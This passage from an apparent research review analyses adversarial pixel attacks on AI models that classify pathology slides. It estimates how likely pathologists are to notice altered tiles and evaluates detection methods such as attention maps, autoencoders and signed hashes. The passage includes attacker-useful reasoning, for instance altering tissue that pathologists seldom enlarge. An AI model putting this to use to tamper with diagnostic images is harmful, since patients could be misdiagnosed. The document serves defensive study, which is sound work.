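### Why false alarms are easier to cause than missed tumours

TITAN's accuracy under attack was 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Of the dataset's 399 slides, 160 contain tumour, so a model that reported tumour on every slide would be right 40% of the time. TITAN's score is close to this, so the altered tile probably caused false alarms on nearly all the normal slides and left most of the tumour slides correctly classified.

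Another test by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took slides that the models had classified correctly, chose 16 tiles at random from each and attacked the tiles one at a time. The attacks succeeded more often on normal slides than on slides with tumour.

This fits the way developers usually define tumour detection. As *Attention2Minority* (2023) explains, the model's task is to predict whether a slide contains any positive tiles, so a single positive tile makes the whole slide positive. Suppose a slide has 1,000 tiles, 40 of them with tumour, and the model uses the highest tile score as the slide's score. An attacker would have to alter all 40 tiles to hide the tumour, but only one tile to cause a false alarm on a normal slide.

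Liu and colleagues sometimes turned a tumour slide into a "normal" one by altering a normal tile, which they call somewhat counterintuitive. This would be impossible under the strict rule, but attention could explain it. In the simplified model from earlier, if the 40 tumour tiles score 5 each and the 960 normal tiles score 0, the tumour tiles have 86% of the weight and the model classifies the slide as tumour. If an attacker raises the score of one normal tile to 10, that tile gets 76% of the weight and the tumour tiles' share falls to 21%. The weighted average drops to 0.21, and the model classifies the slide as normal although every tumour cell is unchanged.

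Something like this probably happened in the experiments. A randomly chosen tile normally has very little weight, so the alteration must have greatly increased its influence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the weaknesses of the network that reads the tiles from those of the network that combines them. TITAN also models relationships between tiles, so a weighted average only roughly describes it.

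The difference between the two errors matters for the patient. A false alarm gives the pathologist a reason to re-examine a slide that has no tumour, but when the model wrongly classifies a slide as normal, the pathologist may look less closely at a slide that has one.

### More tiles or stronger noise?

An attacker can try to do more damage by altering more tiles or by altering one tile more strongly. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the tumour and kidney tasks. The table shows the percentage of kidney slides classified correctly in each experiment.

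| Experiment | Alteration | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the strength | One tile, 4 grey levels | 89.78 | 66.41 | 81.70 |
| Varying the strength | One tile, 64 grey levels | 89.60 | 51.29 | 76.37 |
| Varying the number | One tile, 4 grey levels | 94.16 | 56.70 | 79.73 |
| Varying the number | Eight tiles, 4 grey levels | 71.48 | 33.68 | 26.80 |

Making the noise 16 times as strong lowered TITAN's accuracy by 5 percentage points, while altering eight tiles instead of one lowered it by 53. CHIEF lost almost no accuracy from the stronger noise but 23 points from the additional tiles. With eight tiles altered, TITAN did far worse than always predicting the most common of the three cancers, which would be right about 58% of the time.

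Small differences in this table are not very reliable. Altering one tile at 4 grey levels should give similar results in both experiments, but PRISM's accuracy differs by nearly 10 points between them.

On the tumour task, the strength of the noise made more difference for CHIEF. Increasing the noise in a single tile from 4 to 64 grey levels lowered its accuracy from 63.59% to 47.48%, while altering eight tiles instead of one lowered it from 61.74% to 41.95%. For PRISM, stronger noise lowered accuracy by only 2 points and more tiles lowered it by 17. TITAN's accuracy had little room to fall, since one altered tile had already brought it close to 40% in most of the tests.

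Strengthening the noise in one tile probably has diminishing returns, because the tile's attention weight can't exceed 100% and may fall if the tile is very unnatural, as in Yao's experiment. Altering more tiles keeps increasing the effect.

The less effective method is also the easier one to see, which is bad news for a pathologist. Noise of 64 grey levels is above the highest estimate of the doctor's detection threshold, which was 48, and Liu and colleagues accept that people may notice a very strong change to a single tile. This stronger noise would also stay visible for longer as the reader zooms out. At 4×, the tile would be about 100 screen pixels wide. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, its strength would fall from 64 grey levels to about 13, while noise of 4 levels would fall below one.

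Altering more tiles gives a pathologist more places to come across the noise, but the noise in each tile is as faint as before. Eight tiles together cover about half a square millimetre. An attacker who makes many faint changes instead of one strong one therefore does more damage and leaves less to see in any single view.

### Are these changes really invisible?

Liu and colleagues say that a change of 4 grey levels is generally considered imperceptible, and Yao says that people have difficulty recognising an attacked tile. Neither tested this with readers. The volunteers who looked for noise in bird photographs usually recognised it at 4 levels, so a pathologist who has been warned might also see it in pale, even tissue.

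Yao shows examples of tiles altered at 12 and 25 grey levels, much stronger than the 3 levels in the main result, and argues that finding such tiles on a whole slide would be extremely laborious even at high strengths. This argument is partly about searching, since a change that is obvious in one tile may be hard to find among 13,255 tiles. Yao also says that pathologists work mostly at low magnification. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that a pathologist looking straight at an altered tile would miss the change.

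Changes this faint may also not survive being saved in a slide file. Neither paper describes saving the altered tiles back into a compressed slide. With the JPEG settings considered earlier, noise of 4 grey levels exceeds half a rounding step for only 23 of the 64 patterns at quality 90, so compression would remove much of the noise's fine detail. Liu and colleagues also restored the models' accuracy almost completely by adding faint random noise to every tile, which suggests the attack may be fragile in other ways.

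### Models that held up better

CHIEF was much harder to mislead than the other two models on most tasks. In the main results, its accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points on five of the six tasks under all four attack methods. On one of these five, distinguishing the same two lung cancers that Yao studied, the simplest method lowered CHIEF's accuracy only from 93.14% to 92.27%. PRISM's accuracy fell from 93.06% to 54.51% and TITAN's from 96.18% to 85.33%.

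Liu and colleagues suggest that size makes models more vulnerable. CHIEF has about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), TITAN about 465 million and PRISM nearly 1.2 billion, and PRISM was the most vulnerable overall. But three models are too few to test this idea, especially when they also differ in design and training. The order also changes with the task, since TITAN lost the most at finding tumours. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more vulnerable, except for their vision transformer.

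Training can help too. After Yao retrained CLAM on slides with altered tiles, its accuracy under attack returned to normal. A version trained with five altered tiles per slide also withstood attacks on more than five. Retraining only the part that combines the tiles also worked well, but Yao cautions that this shortcut has little theoretical support.

An attack on every tile can do less damage than an attack on one if the attacker knows less about the slide. Wang and colleagues added their fixed noise pattern to the tiles of whole slides and tested SlideChat, a model that answers written questions about a slide. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, but it fell further on some tasks, such as predicting progesterone receptor status, where it went from 70.4% to 61.2%. They used the same pattern on every slide, while Liu and colleagues had access to the entire foundation model and computed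 new noise for each slide. The models and tasks also differ, but the contrast suggests that what the attacker knows can matter more than how much of the slide changes.

No independent group seems to have repeated Yao's experiments or those of Liu and colleagues. Both studies used only dense noise within the chosen tiles. The single tile that Liu and colleagues altered contains 262,144 pixels, so their finding does not show that altering one bright pixel could change a slide's result. An adversarial patch covering part of one tile might change it, if the patch received enough of the model's attention, but neither study tested this.

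## Would a pathologist come across an altered region during routine review?

A pathologist can notice an altered tile only if that part of the slide appears on the screen at a magnification where the alteration is visible. Researchers have measured what pathologists look at by logging each movement in the viewing software and, in some studies, by tracking eye movements. These studies used unaltered slides, but the recordings make it possible to estimate how often an altered tile would come into view.

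If a laboratory scans slides only for an AI model and its pathologists still read the glass, they would never see a change to the file. Maira, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* that fewer than about 10% of clinical laboratories have replaced routine microscopy with digital slides or intend to. The estimates below are for pathologists who diagnose from the screen.

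### How pathologists read a slide

Pathologists read slides quickly. In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 pathologists at Ohio State University as they looked for breast cancer in lymph nodes. The pathologists had no time limit and were told to search as they would in the clinic. They averaged about 59 seconds per reading over 1,140 readings of 397 slides. In *Visual attention analysis of pathologists examining whole slide images of Prostate cancer* (2022), 13 pathologists averaged 103 seconds per slide. Reading on a screen does not seem to slow pathologists down. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, which covers 2,047 clinical cases, the mean reading time per case was 2.33 minutes on screen and 2.34 minutes at the microscope.

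Some cases have many slides. According to Maira and colleagues, a pathologist typically reviews 50 to 150 slides for one patient whose prostate has been removed. At 103 seconds per slide, that takes about 1.4 to 4.3 hours, and a single altered slide would get less than two minutes of that time.

Pathologists mostly view slides at low or medium magnification. In *Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology*, Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues (2017) logged the position and zoom of every view as 87 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. The average zoom was about 9×, and the highest zoom in each reading averaged about 28×, on a viewer that went up to 60×. These averages count a brief view as much as a long one, but they support Yao's claim that pathologists work mostly at low magnification.

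On biopsies that the pathologists correctly called benign, the highest zoom averaged only 22×. Since the viewer's lowest setting was 1×, at most 54% of these readings could have reached 40×. In at least 46% of them, the pathologist never saw any tissue at 40×, so an attacker who wanted a false alarm could have altered any tile without the pathologist seeing it at full magnification.

Pathologists use what they see at low magnification to decide where to zoom in. *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (2023) describes how six medical professionals searched for dividing cells. Searching a whole slide at the highest magnification would take too long, so they picked out a few areas where cells were densely packed, moved to medium magnification, and used the highest only to judge a suspicious cell.

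Maira and colleagues saw the same pattern in recordings made through a microscope. Pathologists usually covered the entire slide at low power, and their high-power views typically lay inside the area they had viewed at low power. One recording of a prostate slide showed an area that the pathologist had missed. The pathologist went back to look at it, and the diagnosis did not change.

Pathologists differ in how they search a slide. Mercan and colleagues contrast "scanners", who pan across the slide at a steady zoom, with "drillers", who zoom in and out at one spot after another. Most of their readers leaned towards scanning, with no clear effect on accuracy. Drew, Lavelle and colleagues added eye tracking in *More scanning, but not zooming, is associated with diagnostic accuracy* (2021), which had 92 participants, 72 of them trainees. Those who moved across the slide faster were more accurate,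 but zooming speed made no significant difference.

Experience also affects how pathologists look at slides, although the evidence comes from small groups. Sudin, Searjeant and colleagues (2022), in *Digital pathology*, showed 20 breast biopsies to five pathologists. The more experienced ones read faster, rested their eyes on fewer spots and changed zoom more often. *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study with seven pathologists, used software to find regions that stood out visually but had no bearing on the diagnosis. The less expert readers were more likely to look at these regions and return to them. A conspicuous adversarial patch might therefore attract a trainee's eye more than a specialist's.

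### A simple model of noticing

Suppose that a pathologist views a share f of the tissue at full magnification, and notices an altered tile with probability q when it is in view. The chance of noticing any one altered tile is fq, and the chance of missing it is 1 − fq. If k altered tiles lie at random places, and noticing one has no bearing on noticing another, the chance of missing them all is (1 − fq)ᵏ. The chance of noticing at least one is therefore

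P = 1 − (1 − fq)ᵏ

If the pathologist enlarges a twentieth of the tissue (f = 0.05) and the alteration is so obvious that they always notice it once enlarged (q = 1), the chance of noticing it is 5% with one altered tile and 64% with twenty. If the alteration is faint and q = 0.1, the chance is 0.5% with one tile and about 10% with twenty. These values of f and q are illustrative, but they show that even an obvious alteration to one tile would usually go unnoticed if the pathologist had to come across it by luck.

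### How much tissue do pathologists enlarge?

None of these studies reports what share of a slide one pathologist sees at full magnification, but some of their other measurements allow a rough estimate. Maira and colleagues recorded how fast a pathologist moved a glass slide. The average was 1.8 millimetres per second under the 4× lens and 0.3 under the 20× lens. With their eyepieces, the visible field is 5.5 millimetres wide at 4× and 1.1 at 20×. Multiplying speed by width gives the area that passes through the field each second:

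- At 4×, 1.8 × 5.5 = 9.9 square millimetres.
- At 20×, 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.33 square millimetres.

The 25-by-20-millimetre example slide has an area of 500 square millimetres. This pathologist could cover it in about 50 seconds at 4× but would need 25 minutes at 20×. In one minute at 20×, the pathologist would cover 20 square millimetres, or 4% of the slide.

Pathologists don't spend the whole reading at high power. *An experimental study of pathologist's navigation patterns in virtual microscopy* (Roa-Peña, Gómez and Romero, 2010) followed four pathologists through six slides. The pathologists spent about half their time on close examination and the rest navigating the slide, as Mello-Thoms (2011) points out in a commentary, *The pathologist is not a lonely sailor on the sea*. Half a minute at 20× would cover only 2% of the example slide.

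The lymph-node recordings set an upper limit on how much tissue a reader saw at 40×. Thai and colleagues counted 171,909 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), or about 151 per reading. The viewing area covered roughly 0.18 square millimetres of tissue at 40×. If every fixation had fallen on a new view at that magnification, with no overlap, a reader would have seen about 27 square millimetres, or 5% of a 500-square-millimetre slide. The true figure must be lower because the readers also looked at the slide at low power and returned to places they had already seen.

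An f of 0.05 is therefore a fair guess for a large specimen, though probably on the high side at 40×. But a pathologist could easily view all of a small specimen such as a needle biopsy at 20×, even if many never go up to 40×. A biopsy 15 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide would take only 45 seconds at 20×.

Roa-Peña and colleagues provide the closest direct measurement. Their four pathologists together visited an average of 66% of a slide's area, with a range from 44% to 91%, including views at less than full magnification. The average for one person must have been between 16.5%, if no two visited the same place, and 66%, if all four visited exactly the same places. The four together left about a third of the average slide unvisited, so a second opinion could also miss an altered region.

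The table puts these values into the model.

| Situation | f | One tile, q = 1 | Twenty tiles, q = 1 | One tile, q = 0.1 | Twenty tiles, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large slide, half a minute at 20× | 0.02 | 2% | 33% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Illustrative value | 0.05 | 5% | 64% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Large slide, all 103 seconds at 20× | 0.07 | 7% | 77% | 0.7% | 13% |
| Combined coverage of four pathologists | 0.66 | 66% | Nearly 100% | 7% | 74% |
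| Small biopsy, fully enlarged | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 88% |

Whether a pathologist would come across an altered region depends heavily on the size of the specimen. An attacker who alters one tile of a large surgical specimen can rely on the pathologist not looking there, but on a needle biopsy the alteration itself has to be hard to see.

### Where the altered tiles lie

The probability model places the altered tiles at random. Liu and colleagues did choose their single tile at random, but Yao altered the tiles that received the most attention from the attacked model. On a tumour slide, many of these may well show tumour, which pathologists also enlarge. If a pathologist enlarges half of the tumour, an altered tumour tile has a 50% chance of coming into close view instead of 5%. With q = 0.1, the chance of noticing it rises from 0.5% to 5%.

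Pathologists concentrate on the diagnostic region, and those who do so more are right more often. Nofallah, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images*, analysed 1,073 readings of skin biopsies by 32 pathologists. The odds of a correct diagnosis rose with the share of time spent on the region that an expert panel had marked as most important (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 would mean no association). However, the tiles that influence a model's output will not always be the ones that interest a pathologist.

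An attacker who knows how pathologists work could also avoid altering the regions they zoom in on. Altering random tiles was often enough to change the result, which suggests that altering a tile of fat or plain connective tissue might work. Few pathologists would zoom in there, although noise is easier to see in such tissue.

Clustering also affects the chance of finding an alteration. Twenty adjacent tiles of 512 pixels fit on one large monitor at full magnification, so they would appear together or not at all. When f is 0.05, even an obvious alteration would have only about a 5% chance of appearing on the screen, compared with 64% when the tiles are scattered. At low power, clustering could instead make the alteration easier to spot, because a block of twenty tiles is larger than any one of them.

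### What the low-power view adds

So far the model has ignored everything the pathologist sees at low power. If the low-power pass covers the entire slide, the chance of noticing one altered tile becomes

p = f × q₁ + (1 − f) × q₂

Here q₁ is the chance that the pathologist notices the tile at full magnification, and q₂ is the chance when they see it only at low power. The value p then replaces fq in the original formula.

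For dense noise that averages out as the pathologist zooms out, q₂ is practically zero. Such noise also gives the pathologist no reason to zoom in, so they will enlarge the tile only if something else nearby interests them.

A pathologist may notice a patch at low power if it is still several screen pixels wide at 4×. Suppose f is 0.05 and a pathologist who sees the patch at full magnification notices it nine times in ten. Close viewing then contributes 0.045 to p. If q₂ is just 0.05, the low-power pass contributes slightly more, 0.0475. With twenty altered tiles, adding the low-power pass raises the chance of noticing at least one from 60% to 86%. Even a small chance of noticing a patch at low power matters because the pathologist sees nearly all of the slide that way. Patches are therefore much riskier for an attacker than dense noise, unless the pathologist mistakes them for dirt.

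### Differences between readers

The formula also assumes that each altered tile gives the reader an independent chance to notice the noise. In practice, a reader who cannot see the noise in the first tile probably can't see it in the twentieth. Suppose one pathologist in ten always notices the noise when it is in view and the other nine never do. The average q is still 0.1, but on a fully enlarged biopsy with twenty altered tiles, the chance of detection is 10% instead of the 88% given by the formula. The specialists who judged altered mammograms varied so much that real readers probably fall between these extremes.

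How people cover an image also varies from person to person. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* traces this observation to 1963, when the first eye-tracking study in medical imaging found that people search in individual ways and cover images unevenly. According to *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking research, radiologists who scrolled up and down through one part of the lung at a time covered more of the lung and found more nodules than those who searched each layer before moving on.

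Moving across the slide faster would raise f but probably lower q, because each spot would be in view for less time. At 2 millimetres per second, the highest speed that Maira and colleagues measured under the 20× lens, a pathologist would cover about a quarter of the example slide in a minute, but each spot would be in view for at most about half a second.

### How often do pathologists find small tumours?

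Small metastases offer a partial check on the model because they are real targets of about the right size and pathologists actively look for them. Thai and colleagues used a public dataset in which the position of every tumour is known. Readers gave the correct diagnosis in 94.7% of readings of slides with a metastasis wider than 2 millimetres. For metastases between 0.2 and 2 millimetres wide, the figure was 41.2% in the first experiment and 49.2% in the second. For those of 0.2 millimetres or less, readers were correct in only 3 of 30 readings in the first experiment and 1 of 14 in the second.

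Liu and colleagues altered tiles that are a quarter of a millimetre wide, near the bottom of the middle range. In one example, a pathologist never looked at a tumour 0.27 millimetres wide. In another, a pathologist went through 135 views of a slide with a 0.28-millimetre tumour and still got the diagnosis wrong.

A pathologist can miss a tumour in four ways, which Thai and colleagues define separately. The pathologist may never bring it into view at a useful magnification, have it on the screen without looking at it, look at it for less than half a second without registering what it is, or look for longer and judge it wrongly. The first failure lowers f in the model, and the next two lower q. The last lowers neither, because a pathologist who judges a tumour wrongly has still noticed it. The detection rates therefore somewhat understate how often pathologists noticed the small tumours.

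Even so, pathologists correctly diagnosed slides with one small tumour more often than the model predicts they would find one altered tile on a large slide. The most likely reason is that they know what a metastasis looks like and where in a lymph node to expect one, so their search is far from random. They don't know where an attacker might add noise. A success rate of 40 to 50% is therefore probably too high for a faint alteration of similar size, though a brightly coloured patch could be easier to spot than a small tumour.

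### Rare and unexpected targets

Tumours were also common in these experiments. Three-quarters of the slides in the first contained cancer, as did 40% of each pathologist's slides in the second. Altered slides would be extremely rare, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

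Cytologists, who examine individual cells for signs of disease, also showed the effect when they screened images of cervical cells in a 2011 study by Karla Evans and colleagues. It is therefore among the better-supported findings for pathology, although those images were much smaller than whole slides. It changes the model fairly modestly. A rise in misses from 7% to 30% would lower q by about a quarter, which matters less than the difference between a large specimen and a small biopsy. However, the volunteers knew exactly what to look for, whereas a pathologist reading routine cases is not looking for manipulation.

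A second effect, known in radiology as satisfaction of search, is that someone who has found one abnormality becomes more likely to miss another in the same image. A pathologist who has diagnosed an obvious tumour has little reason to inspect the rest of the slide, so an altered tile elsewhere could easily go unseen. One of the pathologists recorded by Thai and colleagues diagnosed a slide with a 2.3-millimetre metastasis without looking at all of the tumour. This does not test the effect, and it was probably efficient work, since a diagnosis rarely requires seeing every part of a tumour. Most experiments on satisfaction of search used X-rays and other radiology images, so its strength on whole slides is uncertain.

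The best-known experiment on unexpected objects in medical images is also from radiology. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. This is inattentional blindness, which Mirsky and colleagues also suspected in their radiologists.

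The gorilla experiment gives a rough value of q for a conspicuous object that nobody expects, since 4 of the 24 radiologists (17%) noticed the gorilla. If pathologists were equally likely to notice a conspicuous patch at full magnification, and f were 0.05, they would have a 0.8% chance of noticing a single altered tile and a 15% chance of noticing at least one of twenty. For an alteration that is easy to see, these figures are more realistic than those for q = 1, at least when nobody has warned the pathologist.

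There seems to be no equivalent experiment with pathologists and whole slides. Pathologists might do worse because they are familiar with artefacts and may not mention an odd mark, or better because they have to tell artefacts from disease every day and may be more used to asking what such a mark is.

### What experts see at a glance

Specialists can also recognise quickly that something is wrong. In 2013, Evans, Wolfe and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms, and cytologists images of cervical cells, for as little as a quarter of a second. Both groups separated normal from abnormal images better than chance. This is some reason to think that q₂, the chance of noticing an alteration at low power, could be higher than a patch's width in screen pixels suggests. The gorilla experiment is also weak evidence that expertise helps, since four radiologists noticed the gorilla and nobody in a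 comparison group without medical training did.

However, the specialists in the rapid-viewing experiment had spent years learning to recognise the disease they were looking for. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to computed noise or patches, and it can't help with an alteration that has averaged away in the low-power view. The participants were also poor at locating the abnormality. A pathologist who sensed that a slide looked odd would still have to find the altered tile, which on a large specimen could mean searching hundreds of screenfuls at full magnification.

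## What else could reveal a manipulation that the eye misses?

The model's wrong result is itself a clue. Whatever the kind of attack, a pathologist who can see a tumour may overrule a model that reports none. This works only if the pathologist can judge the answer from the slide and trusts that judgement over the model's.

### Which results can a pathologist check?

A pathologist can see whether a slide contains a tumour, and usually its type and grade. Receptor status is much harder to see. The shape of a breast tumour gives some hints. Certain slow-growing types nearly always have oestrogen receptors, so a prediction of "negative" for one of these would look odd. For most tumours the hints are weak, and the laboratory needs a separate stain. Detecting a mutation usually requires a DNA test. Testing a prognosis takes years of follow-up, and one patient's early death still does not prove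 a favourable prediction wrong, because the prediction was a probability.

Attacks also work on predictions of these hidden properties. When Liu and colleagues altered one tile per slide, PRISM's accuracy at predicting a mutation in the IDH genes of brain tumours fell from 88.63% to 51.51%. A laboratory that always runs the confirming test would discover the error. But such models are appealing partly because they could spare some patients the test, and nobody would discover the errors in those patients' results.

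A disagreement between the pathologist and the model is also weak evidence of tampering. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary slides and an attacker alters one slide in 10,000. A pathologist who noticed every error would find about 500 ordinary errors for each altered slide. Overruling the model would protect the patient in every case, but it would rarely lead anyone to suspect tampering.

### How often do experts accept wrong advice?

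Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when there is good evidence against it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. A DNA test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells are tumour, so the team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common sequencing method. The model was a real one that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

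In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the model (7%), an expert who had been right without the model ended up on the wrong side of the threshold, as the model did. In 29 others, the model corrected an expert's mistake. The model also made the experts more accurate on average. When they had unlimited time, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the model was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. If the model was on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, the experts received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 errors would be 27% of those. If it was wrong for ten images, they would be 14%. However, some of the 38 errors might have happened without the model. Everyone did the unaided round first and nobody repeated it, so the experiment cannot separate the model's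 influence from ordinary variation in a person's estimates.

The experts gave the model's estimate almost as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55). An expert whose own estimate was 35%, and who saw a model estimate of 10%, would tend to settle in the low twenties and cross the threshold. A ten-second countdown made the two weights nearly equal. It did not make harmful reversals more frequent, but the estimates after those reversals were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. More experienced participants relied on the model less. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) caution in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier report on the same experiment, that participants may have been less careful than at work, partly because they had no clinical information about the patients.

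A study of cancer diagnosis comes closer to the case of a model that hides a tumour. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The model sorted each slide into one of four classes, from normal tissue to invasive cancer. The pathologists recognised 88.8% of invasive cancers with the model and 82.7% without it.

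The model missed 6 of the 39 cancers, so the pathologists made 48 readings with wrong advice about a cancer. They missed the cancer in 19 of these (40%), but in 14 of the 19 they also missed it without the model. In the other five, about 10% of the 48, the advice may have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The model also called three precancerous lesions invasive, and the pathologists corrected all three.

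The screen also showed the model's confidence, which was low for all six missed cancers. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists did not take this into account, and propose a pop-up warning. Such a warning might help against some attacks. Wang and colleagues found that their noise pattern tended to spread the model's probabilities over several wrong answers, which would lower its confidence. But an attack aimed at one particular wrong answer could leave the model confident in that answer.

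Results from radiology are more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Starting with correct suggestions makes the experiment more realistic, because a hospital's model would also have a record of being right before anyone attacked it, although the rate of wrong suggestions was high.

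*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts across medicine follow wrong advice less often than novices. Evidence from pathology is still limited. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites a small study in which pathologists trusted a model regardless of its accuracy. That result is hard to reconcile with the frequent corrections in the larynx study.

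None of these experiments involved an attack. The six cancers that the larynx model missed were also hard for people, because the tissue was crushed or cut at an awkward angle. An attacker can make a model fail on an easy slide, where a pathologist is much more confident. So when the tumour is large and typical, I expect pathologists to overrule an attacked model more often than these figures suggest.

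It also matters whether the pathologist or the model reads the slide first. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, lists several roles for an AI model, including sorting slides by urgency before anyone reads them and checking for missed cancers afterwards. If the pathologist commits to a diagnosis before seeing the model's result, a wrong result cannot sway the first reading, and any disagreement is on record. A slide with a hidden tumour may get too little attention if the model decides which slides are examined carefully. Time pressure and fatigue make it harder to question the model, according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*.

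### Looking where the model looked

An attention map colours each tile by its weight in the model's result, so a pathologist can go straight to the most influential tiles. Twenty tiles of 512 pixels fit on one large monitor, while the whole slide would fill nearly a thousand screens. If a pathologist normally enlarges 5% of the tissue and notices faint noise 10% of the time when it is in view, the map raises the chance of noticing an altered tile among those twenty from 0.5% to 10%. For an obvious patch, the chance rises from 5% to nearly 100%.

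Software could also search the map for tiles with implausibly large weights. But a normal-looking map does not prove that a slide is intact, because the second version of Yao's attack avoided most such extremes. The method needs a model that uses attention and a viewer that displays it.

Wang and colleagues made a finer map showing how closely each part of a tile matches the model's overall summary of that tile. In the original tiles, the high values followed the tissue structures. After the attack, they were scattered with no clear pattern. A pathologist might recognise that such a map makes no sense even without being able to see the noise, but the team printed examples from only three tissue types and did not test readers. Providing a map also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The pathologists in the larynx study could switch on a heatmap but still missed the cancer in those 19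 readings.

### Comparing the stored copies of a slide

If an attacker changes only the full-resolution image, it will no longer match the smaller copies in the file. Software can check for this by shrinking the full-resolution image and subtracting it from the next smaller copy. In an intact file, only small differences from compression and rounding should remain.

Suppose the next copy is four times smaller in each direction. A patch 50 pixels wide would leave a strong difference about 12 pixels across, which software would almost certainly detect. One pixel changed by 255 grey levels would leave a difference of about 16 levels. Independent noise of 4 grey levels would leave a difference of only one level, probably less than the differences due to compression. Software might still detect the noise by averaging over a tile, which has 16,384 pixels at the smaller size, but it would need a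 baseline for how large the differences normally are in that kind of tissue.

Comparing the large image with its smaller copies requires only the file. The comparison fails if the attacker rebuilds the smaller copies from the altered image or changes the slide before the scanner makes them. It also fails if the viewer or server generates the smaller copies from the large image.

### Quality-control software

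Quality-control programs detect blur, folds, bubbles and pen marks so that a laboratory can rescan a poor slide or leave the damaged areas out of the analysis. They are not designed to detect attacks, but they could stop one by accident if they misclassify an adversarial patch as dirt and exclude the tile containing it before it reaches the model.

Whether software catches a manipulation depends heavily on the magnification it works at. HistoQC, a free program that Andrew Janowczyk and colleagues published in 2019, usually works at about 1.25×, where each pixel averages a block of 32 by 32 pixels from a 40× scan. At that scale, a patch 50 pixels across shrinks to less than two pixels, a single altered pixel changes the average by at most a quarter of a grey level, and noise of 20 grey levels, independent in each pixel, falls to 0.6. A program that works at 10× would have a fair chance of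 catching the patch, but little chance of catching the single pixel or the noise.

### Software that looks for anomalies

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short description and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal tissue, it rebuilds normal tiles well and should rebuild strange ones badly. The software measures the difference between the original tile and the rebuilt one, often as the average squared error, and flags the tile if the difference exceeds a threshold.

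For the Finnish master's thesis *Practical Attack and Defense Methods for Integrity of Deep Neural Networks*, Aukeala (2024) built an autoencoder to protect the IBM mitosis detector that Korpihalkola and colleagues had attacked. It could detect changes as small as a few pixels. But it generalises poorly, and a laboratory would have to retrain it after any significant change in image quality or colour, which a new scanner or software update might cause.

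The choice of error measure matters for such small changes. On a 0 to 1 scale, a pure yellow pixel on a dull purple nucleus adds about 0.00008 to the average squared error of a 64-by-64 tile. If the autoencoder is typically off by 8 grey levels, the average is already about 0.001, so the yellow pixel raises it by only 8%. The average may well vary by more than that between normal tiles. Also measuring the largest error in the tile would improve the chance of detecting the pixel.

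Wang and colleagues instead trained two networks on both clean and attacked tiles. The smaller network detected 99.66% of attacked tiles and correctly identified 98.69% of clean ones. The larger detected 99.78% of attacked tiles and correctly identified 99.52% of clean ones.

These rates are excellent for a single tile, but a slide has thousands. On a clean slide of 9,500 tiles, the smaller network would raise about 124 false alarms and the larger about 46. If an attacker added the noise to every tile, nearly all 9,500 would trigger an alarm and the slide would stand out. But the alarm from a single altered tile would be hard to distinguish from the false ones. The network also learned to recognise only one family of noise patterns, so its results may not apply to a patch, a yellow pixel or noise from another method. The main advantage of an autoencoder is that it doesn't need examples of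 attacks.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash depends on every bit of a file, so changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different value. With a modern method such as SHA-256, the chance that an altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A hash therefore works equally well against a patch, a single changed pixel and the faintest noise. A computer can check a slide of a few gigabytes in seconds.

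An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace its stored hash. A digital signature prevents this by combining the hash with a secret key. The scanner would sign each file at creation, and the viewer and the AI software would check the signature with a matching public key before opening the file.

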